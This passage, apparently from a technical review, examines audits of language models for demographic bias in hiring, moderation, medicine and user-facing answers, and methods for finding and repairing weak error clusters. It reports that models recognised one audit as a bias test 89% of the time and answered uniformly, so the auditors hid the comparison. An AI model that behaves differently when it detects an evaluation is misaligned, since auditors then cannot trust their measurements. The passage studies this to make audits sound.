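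An interval that just excludes zero is even weaker evidence of a disparity here than it would be alone, because the data has four ethnic groups, which allow six pairwise comparisons, and this is one of the wider gaps. Mehrotra and colleagues tested all four groups together and got a p-value of 0.161. If the model erred equally often for every group, chance would produce differences at least this large about 16% of the time. They also ran more than 20 such tests, across three datasets and three ways of prompting the model. To limit false alarms, they applied a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, lowering it to about 0.002. Their smallest p-value was 0.031, so no test met the corrected threshold.

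The model's error rate was similar across groups in the other two datasets, which cover irony on social media and hate speech in tweets about Brexit. Half of the raters of the Brexit tweets were Muslim immigrants to the UK. One group called 21% of the tweets hateful and the other 5%, yet the model disagreed with the two groups about equally often. A model can have equal error rates across groups and still make opposite errors, flagging too little by one group's standards and too much by the other's.

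Age made more difference in the paper's main experiment, in which GPT-5.2 estimated how offensive people found a set of Reddit comments. Its estimate was off by 14 percentage points for raters aged 18 to 34 and by 28 for those aged 50 or over.

### Callbacks for 24,024 pairs of job applicants

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adopted a matched-pair design that economists have long used to study employers. For each of 6,006 real US job postings, they created four pairs of fictitious applicants. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The researchers told each of 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

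GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs only the White-named applicant got a "yes", and in 443 pairs only the Black-named one did. The gap is

$$\frac{953-443}{24{,}024}=2.12\ \text{percentage points}$$

If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with different answers should split like coin tosses, about 698 each way with a standard deviation of 19. The actual split is more than 13 standard deviations from even. McNemar's test expresses the same comparison as

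$$\chi^2=\frac{(|953-443|-1)^2}{953+443}\approx 186$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The four pairs that share a posting aren't fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole postings, which gave a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points. For comparison, they cite a field experiment with 108 large US companies, in which human recruiters and their systems favoured White names by 1.6 points.

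### Identity terms and dialect, from 2018 onwards

The best-known early audits tested toxicity classifiers. Dixon and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, filled sentence templates with different identity terms and found that a classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Terms like "gay" appeared disproportionately in abusive comments in its training data, so the classifier learned to treat them as signs of abuse. Sap and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive, partly because the human raters who labeled the data had marked harmless tweets in African American English as offensive.

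Borkan and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed measures that separate the ways a filter can fail a group. Like the threshold-free measure in *Lost in Moderation*, each compares the scores s of a random toxic and a random harmless comment, but they draw the comments from different places:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Subgroup AUC}&=P\big(s(\text{toxic, group})>s(\text{harmless, group})\big)\\
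\text{BPSN AUC}&=P\big(s(\text{toxic, rest})>s(\text{harmless, group})\big)\\
\text{BNSP AUC}&=P\big(s(\text{toxic, group})>s(\text{harmless, rest})\big)
\end{aligned}$$

"Group" means comments that mention the identity, and "rest" means all others. If a filter adds 0.3 to the score of every comment that mentions Muslims, the subgroup AUC doesn't change, because the order of those comments stays the same. But the BPSN AUC falls, because harmless comments about Muslims score higher than some abuse of other people. A website that removes everything above one threshold would then delete too many harmless comments about Muslims. A low BNSP AUC indicates the opposite problem, in which abusive comments about the group score lower than harmless comments about other things.

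*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested general language models rather than filters. The researchers gave models texts in African American English and in Standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked for judgements about the speaker. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical trials convicted them and sentenced them to death more often. The same kinds of model gave more favourable answers when the researchers named the race.

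Later work on dialect has also looked at what a model does with a user's own text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports the behaviour its title describes, which could mean that people who ask for help with a text get it back in a different dialect without asking for the change.

### Newer models in hiring, lending and medicine

In the audit by Gao and colleagues, none of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Nine gave Black-named applicants more callbacks, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and seven of those gaps remained significant after correcting for the testing of 14 models. The largest gap was in Llama-3.1-8B. The other four models, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear gap. Ten of the 12 newer models with gender results gave women more callbacks, by up to 5.8 points.

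The researchers suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected an old bias and then moved towards neutrality. That may be right, but their older generation consists of one model, and another model from the same year, 2023, already favoured minority applicants. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Claude 2.0, made by their employer Anthropic, on 70 yes-or-no decisions such as granting a loan or a visa. They wrote each decision for every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 9,450 prompts. Their discrimination score is the log-odds of a "yes", ln(p/(1−p)), minus the log-odds for a 60-year-old White man. A score of +1 would raise a 50% chance of approval to 73%. Claude 2.0 gave better outcomes to women, non-binary people and people who weren't White, and worse ones to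 people over 60.

Other recent audits have found no reliable difference. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models. The applications differed only in the applicant's name, which signalled one of four races and one of two genders. An earlier study of charitable aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this pattern also appears in fields with more legal oversight. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, applicants with Black-sounding names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, about half the advantage in the earlier study.

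Their audit also shows that an obvious test can reveal little. When four identical applications carried names from four races, the models ranked them equal every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The researchers therefore hid the comparison among applications of different quality and rotated the names between them. In these rankings, the first candidate on the list gained 0.11 positions, about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two effects was not significant.

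A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a gap. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting artificial disparities in the triage rankings. The test recovered a planted gap of 0.50 positions almost in full, but its estimate for a gap of 0.10 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. After collecting more data, they could rule out a ranking penalty larger than 0.052 positions in hiring. In triage, a penalty of up to 0.232 positions could have gone undetected.

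It is well documented that US doctors treat the pain of minority patients less than that of White patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain, varied the patient's race and sex, and compared each answer with the answer for a White man in the same case. In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Every difference in rated pain was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale. The few differences that were significant within a single model favoured Black patients.

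The evidence on opioids is weaker. The smaller study, with four models and six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid. It could therefore have missed a gap as large as the 11-point one among human clinicians in an emergency-department study that Young and Matthews cite, where 56% of men and 45% of women received an opioid. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on the model and its settings, the same White male patient received the high dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

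### Answers that change when nothing else does

A language model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs. An auditor who counts how often an answer changes when the patient's race changes therefore also has to know how often it changes when the prompt stays the same. Young and Matthews call this rate the noise floor. They cite a test in which a clinical system changed its decision in 8.7% of repeated runs, and in 17.9% of those about caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

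In an earlier audit of emergency triage, the same two researchers found that swapping a patient's gender changed the answer 9.9% to 43.8% of the time in five commercial models. The lower figure could be mostly random variation in the models' answers, but the higher one would be hard to explain that way. To reduce this variation in their pain study, they used the same *seed*, a number that determines a model's random choices, for both answers in each pair.

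*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) gave five models a decision about a person, such as a rejected job application, and asked them to explain it. The study changed only the person's demographic cue, usually a name, and compared the two explanations on eight measures, including length, tone and the number of distinct reasons. Across 400 pairs, the explanations showed highly significant disparities on all eight measures, with effect sizes from 0.46 to 0.86 (0.8 is conventionally considered large).

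But these figures come from absolute differences, which can't be negative. Two explanations almost never have exactly the same length, so the average difference will be above zero even if the name has no effect. The effect size is the mean difference divided by its standard deviation, and for purely random, bell-shaped variation that ratio is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sqrt{1-2/\pi}}\approx 1.32$$

Pure noise would therefore count as a large effect, larger than any Veldanda reports. The study has no baseline from repeated runs or from pairs of names within one group, so its main results aren't evidence of demographic bias.

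Signed differences are more informative because random variation tends to cancel out. In this table, a plus sign means the group named first received more words or reasons, and an asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Comparison | Pairs | Difference in words | Difference in distinct reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 105 | +17.3* | +1.25* |
| Racial minorities and White people | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 |
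| Older and younger people | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 |
| Muslims and Christians | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55* |
| People in two minority groups and others | 35 | +3.5 | +0.23 |

The race differences are small and not significant. The result for Muslims (p = 0.032) would not remain significant after a correction for the paper's 25 signed comparisons, and the 40 pairs come from only eight scenarios. It would be troubling if it held up, since a rejected applicant who hears fewer reasons has less to contest.

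Veldanda also found that Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, sometimes wrote an explanation of fewer than ten words for one name and several paragraphs for another. The lengths of its explanations differed by an average of 74 words within a pair, compared with 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Even if the names don't cause these differences, people who receive such explanations are treated very unequally.

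### The same group, signalled differently

Audits of the same model can produce different results because they use different cues for group membership. Claude 2.0's preference for some groups was much smaller when Tamkin and colleagues used names instead of stating race and gender, and its preference for Black people was no longer significant. Young and Matthews cite a test with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed the answers in ways that only partly overlapped.

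In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) saw a similar effect when they asked five open models to write as members of 15 groups, each defined by ethnicity and gender. The models produced fewer stereotypes when the prompt gave a name, such as "Ms. Garcia", than when it described the person as "a Hispanic woman". Although every prompt was in English, the models also switched to another language in up to 10.5% of the texts they wrote as Hispanic people, but in no more than 0.8% for any other ethnic group.

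The surrounding text can reverse an audit's result. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested six open-weight models on job postings with varied wording. Models could favour applicants who weren't White when a posting used inclusive language, but put the same applicants at a disadvantage when it used coded language about cultural fit. An audit that averaged over both kinds of posting might find no bias, even though applicants would face one kind or the other depending on the employer.

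For the same reason, the null results for names don't contradict the dialect findings of Hofmann and colleagues. Vohra and Ravikiran state that their conclusions may not carry over to race conveyed by dialect, explicit statements or photographs.

### Answer quality for different users

Most of the audits above concern people described in a text, but chatbots can also give worse answers to the person asking. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put a sentence such as "I am a senior citizen" before ordinary factual questions, testing 18 identities on three open models and four benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy differed by up to 3.8 percentage points between identities.

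That is the gap between the best and worst of 18 scores, and such a gap is wide even by chance. For 18 random draws from a bell curve, it averages about 3.6 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues also report a steadier measure, the average distance of each identity's score s from the mean of all of them:

$$PB=\frac{1}{18}\sum_{i=1}^{18}|s_i-\bar s|$$

Ten of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark had an average deviation below one point. The largest, 4.5 points, was for gpt-oss-20b on a general-knowledge test. Like Veldanda's measure, this one uses absolute differences and does not subtract the variation between identical runs, so it can't be zero in practice. Most of these effects are small compared with the differences between models, but users would notice a 4.5-point average deviation if it recurred.

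In practice, people reveal more about themselves through how they write than by stating their identity. *Prompt Fairness* (Zhong, Teku and Tandon, 2025) used one language model to rephrase questions as if a White or Black man or woman had asked them. A second model, OpenThinker2-7B, then predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. It was right 60% of the time on the "Black female" versions and 70% to 75% on the other three. Its answers also varied most on the "Black female" versions, with a sensitivity score of 0.28, compared with 0.04 to 0.11 for the others.

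These figures are weak evidence about real Black women. The one published example of a "Black female" question opens with "Hey girl", contains the word "edumacation", and ends with the rephrasing model's refusal to continue because the task relied on stereotypes. The second model received that refusal as part of the question. Zhong and colleagues also don't give a sample size. If they used 100 questions per group, the margin of error on a 10-point gap would be about 13 points.

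*Lost in Translation* (2026) examines a more plausible source of unequal service, fluency in English. Its analysis found that models tend to mirror the organisation and vocabulary of the user's prompt, although the prompt's fluency was only weakly associated with surface features of the reply. Someone who asks in disorganised English for help with an email is therefore likely to get a less organised email. People who use a model to make up for limited English would get less help than fluent writers.

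### Combined identities and missing labels

A disparity may affect only people who belong to two groups at once. If the accuracy figures from Zhong and colleagues were reliable and the four groups were equal in size, comparisons by race and by gender would show gaps of 2.5 and 7.5 points, respectively. Neither would show that the model did 10 to 15 points worse on questions from Black women than on those from the other three groups.

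Auditors who write their own matched pairs can create as many as they need for each combination of demographic groups, but with real texts, every further division shrinks the groups. If half of the 117 sarcasm ratings by Black people came from women, the margin of error for comparing them with White women would be about 13 points instead of 9. Veldanda found no sign that disparities were larger for people in two minority groups, but could easily have missed a moderate increase with 35 pairs.

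Missing labels are also a problem for disaggregated evaluation. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Ch'ng and Chua, 2026) used a rare dataset of roughly 24,000 student essays with demographic labels for the writers. Still, 16.2% of the essays lacked a label for economic disadvantage, and the same share lacked one for disability. If the missing economic labels were mostly from schools with many poor students, the comparison would leave out many of the students it was meant to protect.

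Ch'ng and Chua trained a small language model to grade the essays and compared its errors across groups. They found no significant difference between groups in 15 of 19 tests. When they added each student's demographic details to the model's input, that number fell to 12, and the grades agreed less with those of human graders. These counts don't measure the size of the gaps, because in a dataset this size a trivial difference between two large groups can be statistically significant while a serious one affecting a small group is not.

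### What developers publish about their own models

Anthropic's test of Claude 2.0 is unusually detailed. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers released with their models, such as system cards, and 248 evaluations published after release, mostly by outsiders. They scored how thoroughly each covered bias, unequal performance and five other social impacts, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and the later evaluations averaged 2.64.

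Part of that gap comes from the method. The researchers found outside evaluations by searching for each topic, so those sources nearly always covered it, while a developer's report got a zero for every topic it left out. The scores also measure detail, not the quality of the tests. Google averaged 2.0 on bias and harmful stereotypes, Meta 1.5, OpenAI 1.47 and Anthropic 1.22. All four scored lower, between 0.67 and 1.33, on unequal performance between groups, which is closer to what most audits measure.

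Reuel and colleagues say developers' reporting on bias is declining. Meta, for example, gave detailed results for its early Llama models but only vague mentions for its latest release. An interviewee from a for-profit developer said bias was a low priority partly because of the political climate, and that "it's something we downplay". The decline hasn't been steady, though. The average score for bias fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third, the highest since early 2023, although that quarter had only 11 models.

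### How much of this would help an attacker

The evidence of discrimination is strongest for toxicity filters and dialect. For names, there is evidence of a small bias against Black and female applicants in GPT-3.5-turbo, but recent audits don't show the same bias in newer models. Several of those models favour Black or female applicants by a few points, which Gao and colleagues also count as unequal treatment. All of these hiring and medical results come from invented cases, so they show how models respond to a cue but don't measure how many people lost a job or went without treatment.

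Much of what an attacker could learn from such audits is already public. Tamkin and colleagues released their decision prompts, and Vohra and Ravikiran released their code, prompts and raw responses, so anyone can rerun these tests on a new model. An attacker would have to do so, because the older results go out of date. For example, someone who relied on the gap in GPT-3.5-turbo would be wrong about the direction of the bias in many of its successors.

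The large weaknesses that would interest an attacker most also need the least data to find. With 50 labelled comments of each kind, an attacker could usually detect a gap like the one between 70% and 96.3% accuracy in the earlier example of comments about a religion. The hiring audits needed tens of thousands of queries to establish gaps of one or two points, but gaps that small would be of little use to someone looking for a group that a model handles badly.

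None of these audits measured susceptibility to poisoning, which an attacker would most want to know. Outsiders also can't see how many examples of each group a company's training data contains, or how its staff labelled them, unless the company publishes that information.

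## Do the findings help people understand and repair a model?

A developer who runs one of these tools still has to work out what the model's errors have in common, and then change the model to fix them without causing new ones. Researchers have tested both steps, but rarely on demographic groups.

### Guessing what a cluster has in common

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw the right conclusion from a cluster of errors. Their model detected objects such as trains, giraffes and broccoli in photographs, and an error was a photograph in which it missed the object. They used 20 clusters from Domino, 20 from a similar tool called PlaneSpot and, for comparison, 20 made by drawing missed photographs at random. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 clusters without knowing which method had produced them. For each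 cluster, they saw 20 photographs and described the group they thought the model did badly on, such as "broccoli on pizza".

The researchers then checked each guess by gathering up to 40 photographs that fitted the description. They counted the guess as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that object in general. For 44 of the 180 guesses, they couldn't find the 15 matching photographs they needed.

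| Source of the cluster | Correct guesses | Photographs that fitted the guess, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant, and more than a quarter of the guesses based on Domino were still wrong. Students who looked at a random handful of errors without a tool were right about a third of the time.

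A guess that fitted most of a cluster was no more likely to be correct. Guesses that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs in one of the tools' clusters were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all guesses about those clusters. Johnson and colleagues suggest this happens because the tools search for errors, which can produce misleading clusters like the dentist reviews described earlier. This result is a reason to doubt coherence as a measure of a tool's quality, and MCSD's makers used a version of that measure.

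People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each cluster, and they all agreed on only 25% of the tools' clusters and gave three different descriptions for 30%. Readers of a toxicity filter's errors could easily disagree in the same way. One might see comments about Muslims, another comments about immigration and a third sarcasm, and each reading would lead to a different repair.

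In a user study for *HiBug2* (2025), another tool for image models, four practitioners compared it with its predecessor. All four preferred *HiBug2* on every criterion, but the study did not check whether their conclusions about the model were correct.

A tool that misleads an auditor would also mislead an attacker into wasting effort on a group that the model handles well. But an attacker needs only one weak group and can drop a bad guess after a few dozen queries, while an auditor who wants to protect everyone has to find every weak group.

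### Telling people what the errors have in common

A written description might spare people from guessing what a group of texts that a model handles poorly has in common. Menon and Srivastava gave 24 online workers either a description of such a group from their tool, DISCERN, or example texts from it, then asked them to judge whether new texts belonged to the group. Workers with descriptions were right 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those with examples, and were slightly faster.

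Each worker judged six texts per task. If each worker did one task and half received descriptions, the two groups got 57 and 45 of 72 judgements right. Menon and Srivastava mark only the workers' helpfulness ratings as close to statistically significant. The task measured whether people could recognise a member of the cluster, not whether they could tell that the classifier would get it wrong, so a good description of a misleading cluster would still pass.

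In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could predict a model's failures. Mozannar and colleagues had earlier taught people about the weaknesses of GPT-3.5-turbo and found that they answered exam questions no more accurately with its help. Stringham and colleagues objected that someone may know the model is unreliable on a question and still not know the answer. They asked 20 people whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, taught them its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again.

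After the lesson, 18 of the 20 participants predicted the model's failures better, and the average improvement was large. No comparison group answered the questions twice without the lesson, so part of the gain may come from answering a second time. The participants were doctoral students and their friends, whom the researchers recruited after online workers had misunderstood the task or made little effort.

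The lesson also made people worse at predicting failures on some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think people applied the warnings to the wrong questions. A moderator who hears that a filter is weak on "comments about religion" might likewise start overruling correct decisions.

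The lesson can only be as good as the descriptions in it, so the same researchers tested several automatic ways of producing them. They measured how useful a group would be to teach with two quantities:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{errors in the group}}{\text{all errors}}\qquad \text{error ratio}=\frac{\text{errors in the group}}{\text{correct answers in the group}}$$

For the earlier example of 500 comments about a religion, coverage is 150/500, or 30%, and the error ratio is 150/350, or 0.43. Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least a third of the group wrong. The comments about the religion would just miss that cutoff, although the researchers say it should be lower where mistakes are more serious.

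They then checked whether each method could rediscover school subjects and maths skills that met the cutoff, scoring each from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The method from the earlier teaching study, which clusters embeddings, never scored above 3.25, a level at which descriptions often leave out something important. Giving GPT-4o all the failures and asking what they had in common scored between 2.9 and 4.5. This is also the easiest method for an outsider, who needs only a list of failures and access to a good language model.

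### How Targeted Data Generation chooses what to repair

Adding training data for a weak group can damage the model elsewhere. The tool from He and colleagues, Targeted Data Generation, therefore tests each cluster before anyone writes new sentences for it. It starts with labelled data that the model M didn't train on and groups it into clusters. It then trains a new model, M′, on the original training data plus part of one cluster c, and compares the two models on examples that neither has trained on:

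$$GC(c)=\mathrm{Acc}(M',c_{\text{val}})-\mathrm{Acc}(M,c_{\text{val}})$$
$$IC(c)=\mathrm{Acc}(M,D_{\text{val}})-\mathrm{Acc}(M',D_{\text{val}})$$

GC, *generalisation in context*, is the gain in accuracy on the rest of the cluster. IC, *interference in context*, is the loss in accuracy on the whole dataset. Suppose training on some of the comments about a religion raised accuracy on the others from 70% to 78% but lowered overall accuracy from 95% to 94.5%. GC would be 0.08 and IC 0.005, so the group would be a good candidate. A GC near zero means more data of this kind wouldn't help, either because the model has already learned what it can or because the group is too hard for it.

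The clusters depend on how the tool represents each text. He and colleagues tried three options: general-purpose embeddings, the model's own internal vectors, and internal vectors with the added rule that every example in a cluster must have the same correct label. To choose between them, they take the k clusters with the highest error rates under each option and pick the set with the best balance of average gain and average loss:

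$$C_k^{*}=\arg\max_{C_k}\left[\overline{GC}(C_k)-\overline{IC}(C_k)\right]$$

They ran this on two standard datasets. In SST, the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In MNLI, it predicts whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second.

| Representation | SST: GC | SST: IC | SST: GC − IC | MNLI: GC | MNLI: IC | MNLI: GC − IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose embeddings | 0.0064 | 0.0000 | 0.0064 | 0.0013 | 0.0011 | 0.0002 |
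| Internal vectors | 0.0110 | −0.0002 | 0.0112 | 0.0280 | −0.0017 | 0.0297 |
| Internal vectors, one label per cluster | 0.1319 | 0.1930 | −0.0611 | 0.0434 | 0.0023 | 0.0411 |

He and colleagues used plain internal vectors for both SST and MNLI. On SST the rule supports this choice, because the single-label clusters lowered overall accuracy by an average of 19 points. On MNLI the averages favour the single-label clusters, but the researchers rejected those clusters because a cluster with only one correct label can teach the model to give that label more often. That objection is sensible, but it is a judgement the rule doesn't capture.

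General-purpose embeddings did badly because they scattered the errors across all the clusters. But on photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that outside embeddings worked better than the classifier's own vectors. Their tool clusters partly by error, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the result on text suggests that a developer, who has the internal vectors, may be better placed to use this repair method than an outsider.

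Low interference would also suit a poisoner, but a cluster that improves easily with correctly labelled data need not deteriorate easily with wrong labels.

### Why the tool rejected QQP

The researchers also tried QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora, labelled as duplicates or not. Every way of clustering it gave very high interference, and trial runs with extra data brought no clear benefit. When the researchers read the clusters, they found inconsistent labels. For example, a pair about why the film Deadpool is overrated and whether it is overrated was labelled "duplicate", but a pair about what makes life worth living and whether life is worth it was labelled "not duplicate".

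More examples can't repair a model whose training labels are inconsistent, so the developer has to clean the labels first. Toxicity labels can also be faulty. Sap and colleagues found that human raters had marked harmless tweets in African American English as offensive. A developer who generated more tweets in that dialect and had similar raters label them would probably make the toxicity filter worse.

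### Writing the new sentences

Twelve people with experience of systems like GPT-3 each had 90 minutes to work on one weak cluster. Two of the clusters came from SST and ten from MNLI. GPT-3 wrote sentences similar to those in the cluster. The tool also trained a small *local model* on that cluster alone and highlighted new sentences on which the local and main models disagreed, because the main model was probably still making mistakes there. The person checked the label and added the sentence to the training data if the main model had got it wrong. The cluster was finished when the two models mostly agreed.

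He and colleagues compared this with two repairs that take less work. *Reweighting* gives the worst-performing cluster more weight in training, without adding data. *Paraphrasing* uses a program to reword the sentences already in the cluster.

| Method | SST, weak clusters | SST, overall | MNLI, weak clusters | MNLI, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.45% | 93.77% | 60.57% | 93.46% |
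| Reweighting | 80.37% | 93.49% | 58.57% | 93.46% |
| Paraphrasing | 80.02% | 92.26% | 53.32% | 86.45% |
| Targeted Data Generation, one cluster at a time | 83.60% | n/a | 65.03% | n/a |
| Targeted Data Generation, all clusters together | 83.00% | 94.32% | 64.85% | 93.62% |

Both simpler repairs lowered average accuracy on the clusters they were meant to help. Paraphrasing cut accuracy on one MNLI cluster from 76% to 26%. Targeted Data Generation also needed both of its stages. On SST, accuracy fell below the original model's both when training used the weak clusters without new sentences (80.45%) and when new sentences were generated from randomly chosen examples (78.91%).

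### How many examples the gains rest on

The individual MNLI clusters appear to be small, judging by their accuracies. The first cluster's accuracy rose from 51.85% to 59.26%, which would match a rise from 14 to 16 correct answers out of 27. Nearly all the published figures fit similar fractions, with clusters of roughly 10 to 50 examples. If the clusters are that size, the combined repair added between zero and three correct answers per cluster, or about 11 across all ten.

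The smaller cluster sizes are more plausible, although larger ones could give the same percentages (28 out of 54 is also 51.85%) and He and colleagues put the average size at 88. Ten clusters of 88 examples at 60.57% accuracy would contain about 347 errors, but the original model made only about 321 in the entire test set. The smaller sizes also fit the overall gain of 0.16 points, which is about eight of the 4,908 sentence pairs. On SST, the overall gain of 0.55 points is two or three of the 436 sentences.

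He and colleagues write that every cluster improved, but their results show that seven of the ten MNLI clusters improved and three were unchanged. If each change were an independent coin toss, all seven would go the same way only 1.6% of the time, so the repair probably helped. How much it helped is much less certain, because an accuracy near 50% measured on 27 examples has a margin of error of about 19 points.

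None of the three datasets was chosen to measure demographic groups, so the benefit to marginalised people described in the paper's ethics section is an inference from results on film reviews and sentence pairs. The inference may well be right. However, a demographic group that is rare in the training data will often be rare in the test data too, so a developer who wants to show that a repair helped such a group will usually have to collect more test examples as well as training examples.

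### Retraining on descriptions of the errors

Menon and Srivastava also used DISCERN's descriptions for repair. They trained DistilBERT, a small text classifier, on 1,500 to 4,000 examples. GPT-3.5 then wrote 1,000 more for the weak clusters, using either a description of the cluster or only examples from it.

| Dataset | Original accuracy | New texts based on examples | New texts based on descriptions |
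|---|---|---|---|
| Questions sorted by type | 58.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| News articles | 75.8% | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| Tweets about COVID | 47.7% | 48.1% | 49.1% |

On the questions, nearly all the improvement came from more data, and the descriptions added about one point. Only the difference on news articles was statistically significant. On the tweets, the first 500 new texts based on descriptions raised accuracy to 51.6%, but the second 500 undid more than half of that gain.

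The weak clusters improved far more than these averages. The median error rate in the weak clusters of tweets fell from 72.7% to 31.0% with new texts based on examples, and to 27.8% with new texts based on descriptions. But the researchers had deliberately limited the original training data, and a classifier trained on so little data is easy to improve. He and colleagues recommend their method only as a last step, for a model with few weak groups left.

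Menon and Srivastava also used the descriptions to choose real, unlabelled texts for people to label. Choosing the texts on which the classifier was least confident usually worked better, especially when people labelled only a few. This simple method also matched or beat Edisa in some of the tests described earlier. Anyone who proposes a more elaborate tool for finding errors should compare it with this method.

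In *ToxiGAN*, Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026) trained a network to generate toxic text for each class of hate speech, as extra training data for toxicity filters. They used neutral texts from a language model to keep the output from drifting off topic. Classifiers trained with the extra data had the best average scores on four hate-speech benchmarks, ahead of those trained with data generated in other ways. These averages don't show whether any disparity between groups shrank.

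Many discovery tools still don't extend to repairing the model. *CB-SLICE* (2026) explains a model's error slices using concepts that people can read, but lists the connection to repair as future work.

### Repairs aimed at one kind of bias

Other repairs start from a known kind of bias, such as gender stereotypes, instead of a cluster of errors. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested four such repairs on ten open models with one to seven billion parameters. One repair tells the model to avoid stereotypes. Another, BiasEdit, changes some of the model's weights. The other two remove a direction from its internal vectors, such as the one that separates "he is" from "she is". Each repair targeted gender, race, religion or profession, and the researchers measured its effect on all four kinds of bias.

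They used StereoSet, a test that offers three ways to continue a sentence: a stereotype, its opposite and something irrelevant. The stereotype score, SS, is how often the model prefers the stereotype to its opposite, with 50% as the ideal. The language score, LMS, is how often it prefers a relevant continuation to the irrelevant one. The overall score combines them:

$$ICAT=LMS\times\frac{\min(SS,\,100-SS)}{50}$$

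The overall score for the bias that a repair targeted improved significantly in 20.6% of the 160 experiments. The overall scores for other biases became significantly worse in 31.5% of 480 checks.

But a lower overall score doesn't always mean more bias. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 scores 72. If a repair lowers its SS to 55 and its LMS to 78, the score falls to 70.2, although the model now prefers stereotypes less often. Many of these repairs were also weak. BiasEdit reduced the stereotype score for its own target in 72.5% of runs, but the other three did so in less than half. StereoSet has only 78 items on religion, so one changed answer moves that stereotype score by 1.3 points.

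*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) reports a repair that worked much better on its target and had side effects that are easier to interpret. The researchers trained three open models on gender questions from BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In one question, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model has to say who is a good teacher. Half the questions give enough information to answer, and for the rest the right answer is that nobody can tell. The training made right answers more likely than wrong ones, and the researchers then tested the models on gender and nine other attributes.

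These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta.

| Subject of the questions | Too little information: before → after | Enough information: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (the target) | 69.6% → 89.4% | 87.3% → 97.9% |
| Race or ethnicity | 68.5% → 80.1% | 95.0% → 98.5% |
| Disability | 50.8% → 46.8% | 88.3% → 97.4% |
| Sexual orientation | 73.4% → 67.8% | 86.1% → 98.6% |
| Physical appearance | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% |

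After the repair, accuracy averaged over both kinds of question rose for every attribute in all three models. But the average hides that Llama became more likely to blame or credit someone without evidence on questions about appearance, sexual orientation or disability. For appearance, this meant about 113 more wrong answers out of 788. Accuracy doesn't show whether the model picked the person who fits the stereotype, so these errors could follow the stereotype or go against it.

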